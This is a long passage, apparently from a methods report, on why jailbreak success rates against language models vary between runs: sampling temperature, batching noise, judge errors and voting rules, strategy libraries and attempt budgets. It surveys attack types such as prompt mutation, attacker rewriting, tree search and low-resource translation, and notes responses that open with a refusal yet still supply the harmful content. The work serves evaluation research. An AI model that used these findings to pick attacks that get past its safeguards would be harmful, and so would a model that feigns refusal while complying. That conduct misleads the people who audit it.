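According to Thinking Machines, the calculations that produce a response don't normally depend on the order in which a chip's parallel cores finish. It therefore rejects many engineers' view that this order causes run-to-run variation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave identical results.

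The main cause is variation in the number of requests that the server handles together. When the batch is large, each core can compute a whole sum. When the batch is small, the software may split a sum among several cores to keep them busy and then combine the parts, which changes the order of the additions. The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the service at the time. A server can therefore be deterministic for a given batch and still give the same customer different answers to the same request.

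Thinking Machines tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The company then replaced the three operations whose order of addition depended on the batch (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) with versions that always add in the same order, and all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short responses took 42 seconds with the new versions, compared with 26 seconds before.

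This fix holds for one combination of hardware and software. Another type of chip or version of the software may add numbers in a different order, so a provider that spreads requests over several kinds of machine introduces further variation. Chouldechova and colleagues saw similar variation on their own machines. One of their 49 settings allowed only the single most probable token, yet the responses sometimes differed by a few words. Their judge was a deterministic classifier, so any change in verdict came from a change in the target model's response.

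When repeated responses differ in wording, they usually still get the same label. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text across all five repeats for only 17.6% of Larsen's requests, but the labels agreed for 90.8%. In the Feynman test, the responses diverged only after 102 tokens, and by that point a model has normally either refused or begun to help.

Responses from the providers' own services also vary at temperature 0. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models and compared the responses character by character. Claude Haiku 4.5's responses matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5% of the time. The prompts were harmless because the terms of service ruled out jailbreaks, so the experiment doesn't show how often a refusal would turn into compliance. Some prompts also had very short answers, such as the capital of France. Small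 differences have more chances to appear in long responses, so exact matches would probably be rarer on a typical jailbreak test.

Such noise can also make repeats of the same run look like a series of real attempts. In the experiments for *Depth, Not Breadth*, the researchers found that 100 supposed attempts with one fixed prompt, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, had differed only through noise from batching. Counting the distinct responses reveals this fault.

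### The target's temperature under attack

The effect of the target's temperature on a jailbreak's success rate depends on the attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports an attack whose success rate rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. It also notes that the original tests of three well-known attacks used target temperatures of 0, 0.7 and 1.0. A ranking of those attacks by published success rate therefore partly reflects the differences in temperature.

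In *Strong but Brittle* (2025), by contrast, varying the temperature from 0 to 1.6 made little difference to attack success rates. The attacks targeted models that reason about safety before they answer. The strongest attack kept a high success rate at every temperature, and one attack became slightly weaker as the temperature rose.

These results are compatible. If an attack leaves refusal only slightly more likely than compliance, the target refuses every time at temperature 0 and complies fairly often at 1. If the attack makes compliance nearly certain, a higher temperature can't raise the ASR much and may lower it slightly. This would also explain why Monteuuis and colleagues found that the ASR didn't consistently rise or fall with the target's temperature. Varying the temperature moved the ASR by at most 18 points, and changing the seed moved it by at most 20 in most set-ups.

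The direction of temperature's effect can also depend on the model. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports tests of models working as agents, without jailbreaks, at temperatures from 0.55 to 1.15. One model succeeded most often between 0.85 and 1.0, and another at 0.55. The second was also less sensitive to temperature, perhaps because its top-p and top-k settings already ruled out unlikely tokens.

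Most of these experiments used open models, many with 13 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers can control the settings and the hardware. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) is an exception, and describes an attack that randomly changes the prompt and retries up to 10,000 times. Lowering the target's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the success rate by 0.7 percentage points on Claude Opus and by 27.7 on Gemini Pro. The drop was small for some models because the changing prompts already supplied plenty of variety. But after 10,000 tries, the success rate may be close to its maximum at either temperature, so the comparison doesn't show how much a single attempt depends on temperature.

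Those small open models are now two years old, and results from them may not carry over to current services. Larger models may refuse more or less consistently. A live service may also filter prompts or responses, and any randomness in those filters doesn't depend on the model's temperature. Testers may not be able to set the temperature at all, since Anthropic's newer Claude models no longer accept the setting. In that case, they can still measure the variation by repeating attempts, but they can't tell how much of it comes from sampling.

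When testers can choose the temperature, Larsen's results suggest that setting it to 0 makes reruns more consistent, but the resulting rate describes a target running at temperature 0. If customers use the service at 1.0, that rate can be wrong for them, and for the attack that went from 2% to 20% it would be wrong by a factor of ten.

### The attacker's temperature

When a language model writes the attack prompts, its temperature affects which prompts the target receives, while the target's temperature affects how it answers them. When papers report "the temperature" without naming the model, readers can't tell which model's temperature it is.

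*LIAR* (2024) varied the attacker's temperature and left the other settings at their defaults. The attacker was GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and the target was Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model. On 104 AdvBench goals, the one-attempt rate fell from about 19% at the lowest temperature to about 6% at the highest. The any-of-100 rate instead peaked at a moderate temperature.

At a low temperature, the attacker model writes its most probable prompt, which in this experiment was more likely to work than an unusual one. But it then writes nearly the same prompt again, so its hundred attempts are far from independent. At a very high temperature, its prompts are more varied but worse. The best attacker temperature therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows, and a team that changes the number of attempts without adjusting the temperature may underestimate how effective the attack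 is.

This evidence may not apply to today's automated attackers, which are much more capable than GPT-2 and may lose less quality at high temperatures. The judge also checked only for typical refusal phrases, so it would have counted a response that strayed from the original request as a successful attack.

The same trade-off seems to apply to stronger attackers. *ToolTweak* (2025), which studies attacks on how AI agents choose their tools, reports that the attacker model eventually repeated itself at temperature 0. At 0.7 and above, it followed instructions less well and broke the required output format. The researchers chose a value in between after preliminary runs, but did not publish success rates for the alternatives.

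Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025), in *AutoAdv*, tested an attacker that adjusts its own temperature after each failure. On 100 goals, its success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 95% with the adjustment and 88% without it. Because the temperature kept changing, the experiment doesn't show the effect of any particular temperature. The evidence that the adjustment helps is also weak, because a gap of seven goals or more would arise by chance about one time in ten if both versions had the same true success rate.

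*LIAR* also includes an unintended repeat test, because it reports the one-attempt rate for what appear to be the same default settings in several places, with values of 12.6%, 12.2% and 7.8%. The rates seem to average 100 attempts on each of the 104 goals, which would make the standard deviation of a rerun about 0.3 points at most. Chance can easily explain the gap between the first two values but not the drop to 7.8%, so something the paper does not record probably changed between those experiments.

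## Experiments and human audits of the judge

A language-model judge can give two different success rates for the same responses.

### The same judge, run twice

In September 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute released an open-source tool for running safety tests, which it describes as a way to put its guides on evaluation and red teaming into practice (Japan AISI, 2026). *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) found that the tool's code calls its judge without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applies its default temperature of 1.0. When Tamba repeated the same grading 20 times, items near the boundary flipped between pass and fail. On the worst of these, the verdicts disagreed about 50% of the time, the rate expected if they were random.

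Setting the judge's temperature to 0 reduced verdict flips but didn't eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items still changed even when the judge was restricted to its most probable token. The likely cause is the numerical noise that also makes targets vary at temperature 0. Testers can't set the temperature to 0 when the judge is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8.

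Tamba's seven items were all borderline, so they don't show how common such items are in an ordinary test, and the effect on the success rate depends heavily on how common they are. Suppose the judge is equally likely to score each of 7 of the fictional team's 50 responses as a success or a failure, and always gives each of the other 43 the same verdict. The rerun formula then gives a standard deviation of √(7 × 0.25)/50, or 2.6 points, for one scoring of the 50 responses. Two scorings of the same responses would differ by six goals or more, the gap between March and September, about once in 550 tries. With 20 borderline responses, that would happen about once in 12 tries.

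A judge can flip without being faulty. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked judges which of two responses was safer and found that some changed their vote between runs at temperature 0. They point out that small numerical noise can change a vote only if the judge rates the two responses almost equally, so a flip may just mean that the responses are about equally safe. They recommend averaging repeated runs for such judges.

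A judge's average scores can rank responses well even when its individual scores vary between runs. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test of a judge that scored responses for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The judge scored 30 items five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an item's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the items' true levels stayed near 0.88 at all three temperatures. The items were easy to rank because they came from three widely spaced levels. A jailbreak judge whose scores varied as much would still change its pass-or-fail verdict between runs on any response near the threshold.

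### Ten verdicts instead of one

The largest reported effects of judge noise on jailbreak tests come from Monteuuis and colleagues at Qualcomm. They tested five open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, against four kinds of attack. One makes random changes to a prompt and retries, one has an attacker model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, one searches a branching tree of prompts, and one approaches the request over several turns of conversation. They ran each attack with five seeds and used two sizes of Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, as judges.

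The researchers collected one, five or ten verdicts from the judge and applied their all-of-k rule. Under their standard settings, going from one verdict to ten lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge they tested. For the attack that rewrites after each refusal, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

The judge's temperature had a larger effect. At temperature 0, the all-of-10 rate equalled the one-verdict rate in every combination. This suggests that the ten checks scored one stored response, because ten fresh responses from the target would probably have varied. At temperature 1.0, the ASR was 15 to 54 points lower. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for the multi-turn attack under the all-of-10 rule. The seed usually mattered less, but it changed the all-of-10 rate by 50 points for the random-change attack with the larger judge.

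A modest amount of noise in the judge can produce the fall from 86% to 32%. If the judge labels each successful response harmful 91% of the time, the chance of ten such verdicts in a row is 0.91^10, or about 39%, which would reduce the 86% to about 33%. With one verdict per response, the same judge would give a success rate of about 78%, so most of the 54-point fall would come from requiring ten unanimous verdicts.

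In Monteuuis and colleagues' results, the single-verdict ASR falls when the judge's temperature is raised from 0 to 1.0. This contradicts their introduction, where they write that the change "inflates" the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points. The 54-point figure is for the all-of-10 rule.

The sample size is also unclear. The discussion of seeds refers to a set of 10 prompts, on which one flip changes the rate by 10 points, but the confidence intervals in the appendix are based on 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 cases. Ten prompts and five seeds would give only 50 cases. At a rate of 50%, the 95% interval would be about 13 points either side with 50 cases and 1.4 points with 5,000. The published figures suggest the smaller set, because almost all the rates and differences in the text are even numbers. With 50 cases, each case changes the rate by two points, so even numbers are expected.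 With 5,000, about half of the rounded figures should be odd. A fall of 54 points is too large to be chance even with 50 cases, but many of the smaller differences could be chance.

Judge noise can also affect the attack itself, because some attacks use a judge to decide when to stop searching. Monteuuis and colleagues found that requiring ten harmful verdicts during the search, instead of one, raised the later all-of-10 rate by 12 to 30 points. The stricter search rejected borderline responses that would have failed the later checks. The judge's temperature during the search changed the rate by at most 8 points in most combinations, but by up to 30 for the random-change attack with the larger judge.

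To remove bias from the ASR, Monteuuis and colleagues recommend requiring more than five unanimous verdicts. This removes responses that pass by chance, but it also discards real successes that the judge sometimes misses. If a judge recognises a certain harmful response 80% of the time, requiring nine unanimous verdicts will pass it only 13% of the time, while a majority of nine will pass it 98% of the time. A majority vote therefore seems a better way to correct random errors, though it can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

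### How wrong verdicts change the rate

The formula used earlier for the March and September judges combines the true success rate, α, with the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). With one attempt per goal,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Collecting the terms in α gives

expected ASR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

Even if no attack works, the expected measured attack success rate (ASR) equals the judge's false positive rate (FPR). When the true rate changes, the expected ASR changes by that amount multiplied by the difference between the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and its FPR. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, and a provider patch cuts the true rate from 50% to 30%. The expected ASR falls only from 60% to 48%, so a real improvement of 20 points is measured as 12.

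A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make the comparison between them unfair. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on both systems truly succeed 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the expected ASR is 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system's responses, and 90% and 30% on the second's.

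Chouldechova and colleagues cite another team's finding that two judges frequently mistook one kind of safe response from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models. A provider that changes how its model words refusals could therefore change the ASR without making the model any safer or less safe. Judge errors can also differ between attacks. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters to the prompt, and if these produce more rambling responses that the judge mistakes for harmful ones, the attack's measured ASR will be too high.

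Retries magnify false positives, as the earlier example with 100 attempts showed. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of responses and its errors are independent, even a model that never gives a harmful response will have an any-of-20 rate of

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Independence is the pessimistic assumption here. If the judge instead misjudges every response to 5% of the goals and none of the others, the any-of-20 rate stays at 5%. A real judge probably falls between these cases, because its errors depend on both the topic and the wording of each response. A judge's error rate on single responses is therefore not enough to predict its effect on a test with many attempts.

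### Comparing judges with people

To measure a judge's error rates, testers need verdicts they trust more, usually from people. The largest such audit for jailbreaks, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), collected 6,642 human labels. The team attacked four open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench and five methods: plain requests with repeated sampling, random changes to the prompt, rewriting by an attacker model, and two methods that search for a string of characters to append to the request.

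People rated each response from 1, an outright refusal, to 5, full compliance, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses, and a labelling company rated the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the company's assignments, they agreed with 95% of its decisions about whether a response was harmful. The ratings measured compliance, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful.

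People rated only responses that a first judge, a fine-tuned StrongREJECT model, had marked as successful. Most attempts end in a refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. Schwinn and colleagues report that people rated 1,437 responses (78%) harmful and 5,205 (22%) harmless, but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right, because the researchers also write that the number of responses falls as the rating goes from harmless to harmful.

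The first judge therefore misclassified nearly four in five of the responses that people checked. This proportion doesn't apply to every attack, because the sample contains different numbers of responses from each. The random-change attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gave the judge many chances to mark a harmless response as a successful jailbreak.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses. Each pairing of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The judges did little better on average, and sometimes worse. One widely used classifier correctly classified about 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests, and about 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

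A different threshold wouldn't have helped much. The researchers calculated one judge's area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The area is 0.5 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge. Across the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, this judge's area was between 0.48 and 0.64, so its scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

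How the responses were selected limits what these results show. The human raters saw no clear refusals, which almost any judge scores correctly, and one judge had already misclassified every harmless response in the set as harmful. A judge with near-chance accuracy on this set could still have high accuracy over a whole test. Suppose a test produces 1,000 responses, and 900 are refusals that a second judge scores correctly. Of the remaining 100, 22 are harmful and 78 are harmless, and the second judge scores about 55% of each group correctly. Its accuracy over the whole test is 95.5%. But it counts about 12 of the harmful responses and 35 of the harmless ones as successes, so it reports about 47 successes when there were 22.

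The overall accuracy in this example is high, but the measured success rate is still more than twice the true rate. Schwinn and colleagues' claim that judges perform about as well as a coin toss is therefore too broad for judges in general, but it is a fair warning about the responses that determine the ASR, at least when attacks rarely succeed. Their data also can't show how many real successes the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the responses it rejected.

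That gap affects the correction they propose. They multiply the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirm. In one comparison, this moved the random-change attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. With one attempt per goal, the complete calculation is

true rate = ASR × precision + (1 − ASR) × share of rejected responses that were harmful

The correction keeps only the first term. If the judge missed many successes, the corrected rate is too low, especially for attacks whose successes are harder to recognise.

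Schwinn and colleagues also suggest collecting several responses that the judge marks as successful for each goal, instead of stopping at the first. At a precision of 22%, one such response has a 22% chance of being a real success. Ten would raise the chance of at least one real success to 92% if the judge's errors were independent. Errors on responses to the same request usually aren't fully independent, so the true gain is probably smaller.

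Adding judges has a similar limit. For several requests, the judges in the audit agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, one judge was right only 17% of the time, far below its overall accuracy, which suggests that the judges tend to make the same errors. High agreement can also reflect easy cases. The two judges in Larsen's study agreed on 89.1% of labels, but chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement.

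Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *JailMeter*, where their judge matched human labels on 97.27% of 330 responses. They combined 60 harmful questions with 11 jailbreak methods and sent the resulting prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They dropped responses with typical refusal phrases, so this test also excludes the easiest cases. Their judge splits each response into pieces and extracts those relevant to the original question. Two model-based checks assess whether the extract is relevant and concise, and the judge revises it until the combined score stops improving. Another model then decides whether the extract answers the question.

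The high accuracy suggests that much of the difficulty of judging comes from the clutter that attacks add, such as fictional scenes and disclaimers. But the judge and the human labels also used the same definition of success, a complete and relevant answer to the question. Schwinn and colleagues' labels counted partial compliance as harmful, while the judges they tested were built using other definitions. Some of the apparent judge error in their audit may therefore be disagreement about what counts as success.

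Huang and colleagues compared the definitions used in seven earlier jailbreak studies and found little agreement. Some studies looked for refusal phrases, some asked whether the response addressed the request, and others rated harmfulness or checked responses against a company's safety policy. The result for GPT-4o mini alone doesn't show how well their judge would handle responses from other models.

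### The same attempts under different judges

Nguyen and colleagues compared the three judges described in the first section on eight attacks, three open models and 50 goals. The largest disagreement concerned an attack that translates the request into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the response back into English. Each judge assessed 150 combinations of goal and model:

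| Judge | Successes out of 150 | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of refusal phrases | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT criteria | 4 | 2.7% |

This attack ranked first of the eight under the phrase list and the classifier, and last under the prompted judge. The researchers read 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna, and 31 were the useless back-translations mentioned in the first section. The phrase list had passed all 50 goals for that model. StrongREJECT's instructions require the judge to treat a response with no specific help as a refusal, so such responses scored zero.

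The attack produced four responses per goal, one for each language, and the judges didn't all use the same rule for choosing among them. The phrase list passed a goal if any of the four responses passed. The prompted judge scored all four and kept the highest score, which amounts to the same rule. The classifier assessed only one response, which a separate model chose. The selection rule can't explain the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% if the phrase list and the prompted judge received the same responses, but it may account for part of the classifier's result.

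No judge was strictest on every attack. An attack that hides the request inside a science-fiction story had no successes out of 150 under the classifier and 56 under the prompted judge. Persuasive rewording had 10 successes under the classifier and 79 under the prompted judge. The study has no systematic human labels, so it can't show which judge was right in each case. But if a team switched judges between two tests, the ranking of its attacks by success rate could change completely.

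Nguyen and colleagues also sent the 50 goals to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one response per goal, the ASR was 0% with all three judges. With 100 responses per goal at a temperature of 0.8, the ASR was 100% with the phrase list, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the prompted judge. One of the researchers read the responses and estimated the ASR at roughly 42%, using personal judgment rather than written criteria.

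Retrying exposed successful responses that the single attempt had missed, since even the informal reading found successes on about 21 goals. The more lenient judges counted many more successes. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Panels of judges can disagree in the same way. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used an automated tool called HackAgent to attack two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A fast judge flagged possible successes during each attack. Three other models then assessed the flagged responses, and an attempt counted if at least two of the three called it harmful. A later version of the study, which adds Fable 5.1, uses five judges and requires four of them to agree. The counts for the original two models changed:

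| Attack | Target | Attempts | Two of three judges | Four of five judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree search | Opus 4.8 | 7,826 | 901 | 667 |
| Tree search | Fable 5 | 7,826 | 477 | 393 |
| Rewriting after refusals | Opus 4.8 | 4,346 | 347 | 333 |
| Rewriting after refusals | Fable 5 | 3,766 | 162 | 177 |
| Persuasion | Opus 4.8 | 7,826 | 287 | 235 |
| Persuasion | Fable 5 | 7,826 | 42 | 33 |
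| Fixed disguises | Opus 4.8 | 46,956 | 85 | 80 |
| Fixed disguises | Fable 5 | 46,956 | 21 | 17 |

The two versions almost certainly count the same attempts. The rates imply the same number of attempts in each row, and both versions report that the same software fault stopped the rewriting test on Fable 5 after 27 of 55 subcategories. The new panel lowered the total from 1,620 to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and from 702 to 620 for Fable 5. For tree search on Opus 4.8, the ASR fell from 11.5% to 8.5%. A reader who saw only the two rates might mistake this drop for an improvement in the model.

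A stricter voting rule can't be the only cause, because one count rose from 162 to 177. If the new panel had kept the three old judges and their verdicts and added two more judges, any attempt with four votes out of five would have had at least two from the original three. Every success under the new rule would then have been a success under the old one, and no count could have risen. Some verdicts must therefore have come from different judges, or the same judges must have changed their verdicts. The later version names newer models on its panel, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro.

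The old panel was also less strict in practice than its rule. One of its judges confirmed 99% to 100% of the flagged attempts, so an attempt almost always needed only one more vote from the other two. The new panel's judges differ widely too, with the strictest confirming 20.0% of flagged attempts and the most lenient 66.5%.

The later version keeps each judge's verdict, so its rates can be compared under every voting rule. For the two attacks that ran in full on all three models, the rates were:

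| Votes needed | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of five | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| Two of five | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| Three of five | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| Four of five | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly easier to break than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 looks three times as easy to break when the vote must be unanimous. The attacker model used against Fable 5.1 was also different, so the targets may not account for the whole gap, even if the panel judged perfectly.

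Both panels saw only the attempts that the fast judge had flagged, so neither could recover successes it had missed. The study also has no large human audit of the three models. In a small manual check of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the responses opened by refusing or by taking a defensive or educational tone, and then supplied what the attacker had asked for. One called the request emotional abuse, then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A judge that looked for refusal phrases would count many such responses as failed attacks, and so would a person who read only the first lines.

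## Changes to the strategy library and the number of attempts

Even if the target is unchanged and the judge makes no errors, ASR can differ between runs because the attacker has changed. The maintainers of a red-team tool may add strategies to its library or remove old ones. A tool that learns may start a run with strategies saved from earlier runs. It may also attempt the goals in a different order, and so find its best strategies earlier or later in the run. The testers may also allow more or fewer attempts per goal.

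A new strategy library or attempt budget changes the estimand, but the order of the goals is a borderline case. If the tool shuffles the goals before every run, order adds random noise, but if someone re-sorts a fixed list between March and September, the effect is lasting.

### Adding and retiring strategies

Suppose a library holds ten strategies, each with an independent 10% chance of success on a given goal, and the tool tries each one once. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. With fifteen such strategies, it is 1 − 0.9^15, or 79%. On 50 goals, the expected number of successes rises from about 33 to 40, although the target's safety has not changed.

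Retiring strategies lowers the ASR, which could account for the fictional team's results. If its March library held ten strategies, each with a 5% chance of success, the expected ASR was 40%. Dropping three would lower it to 30% and dropping four to 26%, on either side of the 28% the team measured in September.

New strategies add less when they fail on the same goals as the old ones. If every strategy works 20% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half, ten strategies give an ASR of 45% and fifteen give only 48%. A longer library can also lower the ASR. Suppose the maintainers add five weak strategies, with a 2% chance of success each, to an original ten with a 10% chance each, but the tool still makes only ten attempts per goal and picks its strategies at random. The ASR then falls from 65% to about 54%, because weak strategies take up a third of the attempts on average.

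In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) got an ASR of 75% on Llama 3.1 70B with a library of only human-designed attacks, and 82% with one that also included attacks proposed by a language-model agent. They give one figure for each library and don't report how much it varies between runs. If each figure covers their 240 HarmBench goals once, two equally strong libraries could differ by seven points or more about 6% of the time. A gain from the added attacks is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

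Their tool also shows that a library can change without anyone deciding to change the test. The agent searches for research papers from the past year, writes code for promising attacks and tries each one on a small set of goals. It reworks any attack that succeeds less than 30% of the time. A team that lets the agent update the library before each test will therefore use a different library in September than in March, because researchers will have published more papers in between.

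### Learning during and between runs

A learning tool's success on one goal depends on what it found on the goals before it. Imagine that a tool succeeds on 20% of goals until it discovers one strong strategy, and on 50% afterwards. If it discovers the strategy on the fifth of 50 goals, it should succeed on 47% of them on average, but if it does so on the thirtieth, the average falls to 32%. If one particular goal reveals the strategy, that goal's place in the list largely determines the score. This is one source of the shared, run-level variance that adding goals doesn't average out. Fixing the order of the goals removes the part that comes from shuffling, but the tool may still find the strategy earlier or later by chance, depending on what it tries.

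If the tool saves the strategy, the next run starts at 50%. The second run is not a repeat of the first, because it starts with a strategy that the tool had to find during the first. A team that ran this test twice would see the ASR rise from 32% to 50% and might wrongly conclude that the model had become less safe. This can easily happen in practice, since Zhou and colleagues let users load AutoRedTeamer's memory with data from earlier sessions, including which attack combinations had worked.

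*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Microsoft Research that chooses each test based on the results so far. In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered every risk category and found no failures, but the 13th found one. The tool then concentrated on the weaknesses it was finding, and 58 of the last 87 tests went to two categories. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that finding a failure early can steer the search towards similar strategies. A run that missed that failure might have concentrated on other categories and ended with a different attack success rate.

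Zhang and colleagues' largest experiment varied both the attacker and the judge. Seven models each served in both roles, giving 49 pairings, all tested against Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The share of tests that found a failure ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. When they removed the attacker and sent fixed prompts instead, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 5.5% across the seven judges. The tool also counts faults such as invented facts and needless refusals, and it deliberately returns to whatever has failed before, so these figures are not jailbreak success rates in the usual sense.

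Zhang and colleagues attribute 73.9% of the variation among the 49 rates to the attacker, 5.6% to the judge and 20.5% to the particular pairing. The attacker's share depends heavily on one model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the average failure rate was 58%, while the other six attackers averaged between 13% and 26%. Without GPT-5.5, the attacker's share drops to about 40%, based on the published averages and variances.

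Each pairing had only one run, so the 20.5% reflects both real differences between pairings and chance. It corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. The runs for which Zhang and colleagues give counts had roughly 285 tests each. At that size, chance variation in independent tests would produce a standard deviation of only about 2.6 points. The remaining variation could be a true effect of the pairing or the result of searches that happened to take different paths. Only repeated runs of the same pairing could separate the two.

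Zhang and colleagues do offer evidence of stability, but only within individual runs. They plotted the cumulative failure rate as seven of the runs grew from 15 tests to 285, and no run's rate moved by more than 1.5 points between 225 and 285 tests. A cumulative average has to settle eventually. Even if the last 60 tests had failed 10 points more often than the first 225, the overall rate would have risen by only about 2 points. A flat curve shows that one run has become long enough for its average to stop moving, but a second run could flatten out at a different level.

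### The number of attempts

The attack that sampled 392 responses per goal became known partly through a lopsided comparison. Its developers reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, against 31% for a rival attack that refines its prompt over 500 steps. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out that the developers had judged a single response to the rival attack's final prompt. For their own attack, the developers had used a scoring model to pick the most promising of all 392 responses and judged that one.

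With 392 responses, even an attack with a 1% chance of success per response can be almost certain to succeed at least once, so the published figures don't show which attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a closer comparison, which would also score 392 of the 500 prompts that the other attack produced as it ran.

Nguyen and colleagues found that giving two attacks the same attempt budget reversed their ranking. On Vicuna, with the prompted judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request first scored 64%, and one that hides it in a story scored 32%. The rewriting attack had five separate searches per goal, each with up to five rounds, while the story attack had a single response. The researchers then limited both to five responses per goal by sampling the story prompt five times and cutting the rewriting attack to one search. The story attack rose to 66%, and the rewriting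 attack fell to 16%.

For the rewriting attack, this change altered both the number of responses and the number of separate searches, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. Rough arithmetic suggests that the separate searches mattered a lot, since five independent searches with a 16% chance each would succeed on 58% of goals, close to the original 64%. The same arithmetic predicts 85% for the story attack, from five tries at 32% each, but its actual rate was lower, presumably because some goals were much harder than others. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment, but shifts of 34 and 48 points are far larger than the variation expected from rerunning an attack on 50 goals.

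*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of attempt budgets. It compared 11 attacks under shared limits on the number of responses from the target. Eight could use up to 100 responses per goal, and the other three tried a short fixed list of prompts and then stopped. The limit counts every response the attacker obtains, including refusals, blocked answers and responses used during warm-up. Meta's Llama Guard 4 was the judge.

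On Llama 3.1 8B and 200 HarmBench goals, the order of two attacks depended on the limit:

| Responses allowed per goal | Tree search | Random changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

The gap at five responses is far too large to be chance. The gap at 100 is only nine goals, and two equally strong attacks would differ by that much about 6% of the time, so the firmer conclusion is that the tree search's early lead disappears. On a second set of 100 goals, averaged over five targets, an attack that revises its prompt after each refusal ranked last of eight with one response, third with five and sixth with 100. One attack, however, ranked first at every budget.

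The confidence intervals in He and colleagues' paper come from resampling the goals 2,000 times. They note that these intervals cover variation from the choice of goals but not from rerunning a random attack. Their tables seem to contain some of that second kind of variation. They tested the attacks with two attacker models and repeated the results of any attack that uses no attacker model, which they describe as identical in both settings. But for the random-change attack on HarmBench, the second set of figures is lower than the first on all five targets, by 0.5 to 6.5 points.

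The largest difference is on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, with 92.0% in one set and 85.5% in the other, a gap of 13 goals out of 200. Chance would produce a gap that large on any one target about one time in 25, and it is more likely to do so on at least one of five targets. The two sets therefore look like separate runs of the same test, although an unrecorded change can't be ruled out. Either way, the 4.5-point gap between the two attacks at 100 responses is smaller than the 6.5-point gap between the two results for the same attack on gpt-oss-20b.

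Changing the attacker model can change ASR even when the strategy library stays the same, because some models carry out the strategies better than others. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5 7B with a Mistral model of similar size, one attack's average ASR on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, while the averages for the other six attacks that use an attacker model changed by at most 5.1 percentage points.

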